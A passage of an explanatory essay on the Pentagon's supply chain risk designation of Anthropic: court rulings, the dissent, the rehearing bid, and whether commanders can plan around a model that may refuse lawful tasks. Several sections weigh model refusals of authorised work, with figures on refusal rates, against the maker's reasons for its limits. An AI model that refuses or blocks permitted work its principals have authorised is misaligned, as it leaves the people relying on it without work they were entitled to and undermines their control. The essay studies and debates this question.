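Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, this escalation channel would have led outside the chain of command to a private company. Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

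Even as an offer, a call to an executive was a poor design for urgent cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and could barely reach its own battalion. An executive who answered such a call would probably know less about the situation than the people calling, and their commander could not hold him to account if he got it wrong. The delay would matter much less for a planned surveillance programme, where a decision can wait a week, but the question of who should decide would remain.

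In the other incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a Pentagon software contractor questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, that January. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin's order gives the incident less weight, because Michael named no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and before the Pentagon applied the label, Amodei had told it that the company did not object. The incident therefore involved neither a refusal by Claude nor a withdrawal of the model, but it shows that a supplier's remark to a third party can be enough to make a commander doubt the supplier.

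### Two laws, two results

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She held that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. She added the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

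On 25 September the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The case concerned the other law, which covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulation. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that a supplier's reasons for what it does to its product don't matter under this law.

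Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her description of the choice contractors would now face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

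The majority's reading is very broad. Every large AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making nerve gas, so all of them manipulate their products in this sense. The law does not require the Pentagon to exclude them, and the secretary must first find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The ruling therefore leaves it largely to the secretary to decide which refusals endanger national security. Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would have to treat a model with openly declared refusals like any other product that does not meet its needs, and buy a different one. Before the ruling, the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* had remarked that the Pentagon did not simply wind down its relationship with Anthropic.

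Timing may also have influenced the appeals court when it declined in April to suspend the label. The court said it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The September ruling may not last. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government had opposed the request. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case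 Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request because it had overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

### Planning around a system that may decline

The Pentagon's practical argument is that a commander cannot plan around a system that may refuse a lawful task. The appeals court's majority imagined a "critical defense system" that might "fail to engage". Testing can reduce this uncertainty, but only with many tests. If testers send a model 3,000 lawful requests and it refuses none, they can be about 95% confident that it will refuse fewer than one in 1,000 requests of the same kind. A headquarters that sends it 10,000 requests a day could still receive up to ten refusals daily.

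Refusals also tend to cluster. If all ten were among the 100 requests that day that described violence, the model would be refusing one in ten of those requests. A war produces more requests of this kind than a peacetime exercise does. Testers could examine them separately, but only if they know which features of a request trigger a refusal.

One reply to the Pentagon is that language models are unpredictable whether or not they refuse. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A model that never refuses can still summarise an intercept wrongly, and the officer may not notice, whereas a refusal at least tells him to use another tool. This is a good reason to keep language models of any kind away from tasks that must be done in seconds. It does not fully answer the Pentagon, because the refusals a supplier chooses come on top of the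 model's ordinary mistakes.

The other part of the Pentagon's case is about who should set limits. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a government that permits too much, but they have no such power over a company. A headquarters with models from five suppliers might also have to follow five sets of rules, and a less scrupulous company could use the same leverage to protect its own business. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. (Thayer had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.)

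### What the maker knows

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its models fail. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. If a maker says its product is unfit for a purpose, an armed force should have its own test results before overruling it. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful only because legislators had not yet considered it.

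Anthropic also argued that a supplier may set terms for what it sells. The Pentagon had accepted these terms before, and had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A limit both sides have signed is also easier to plan around than a refusal an analyst doesn't expect.

Directive 3000.09 already governs autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon could point out, but under an "all lawful uses" clause, the permitted uses would grow whenever the department relaxed the directive. A restriction written into the contract would stay in place until both sides agreed to change it. Anthropic considered this a safeguard, but the Pentagon objected that it gave a private company a veto over public policy.

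A weakness of the argument from reliability is that it justifies only a temporary ban. If the problem is that today's models make too many mistakes, the contract could specify a test and lift the ban once a model passes it. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and no test result would settle that objection.

### Refusals that the state specifies

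The courts decided whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, but not whether the government could write the refusals itself, test them and appoint someone to review them. That arrangement would meet much of the Pentagon's objection, since the majority was concerned about refusals of tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary.

The Pentagon already tests each new model and can ask the supplier for changes, which is part of what it would need to specify refusals. It could require, for example, that a model decline to propose any target on the no-strike list. Testers would then send the model both requests it should refuse and lawful requests that look similar, and measure its errors on each. They would have to repeat this for every replacement model, since new training can change refusals unintentionally.

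Someone would also have to review the refusals that remain. If a headquarters received ten a day and each took 20 minutes, the reviews would take one officer a little over three hours. That is manageable for target files, which can usually wait. For missile defence the review would come too late, so the Pentagon would do better to use software that cannot refuse, or to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds to a refusal.

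The reviewer, like a red team, would need some independence from the commander whose request the model had refused. A department that writes its own list of refusals can also shorten it just before an operation. Congress could prevent this by putting the most important refusals into law, which would also mean that elected representatives had chosen them. But statutes change slowly, so if one of these refusals blocked a legitimate defence, commanders would need a lawful way around it before Congress could act.
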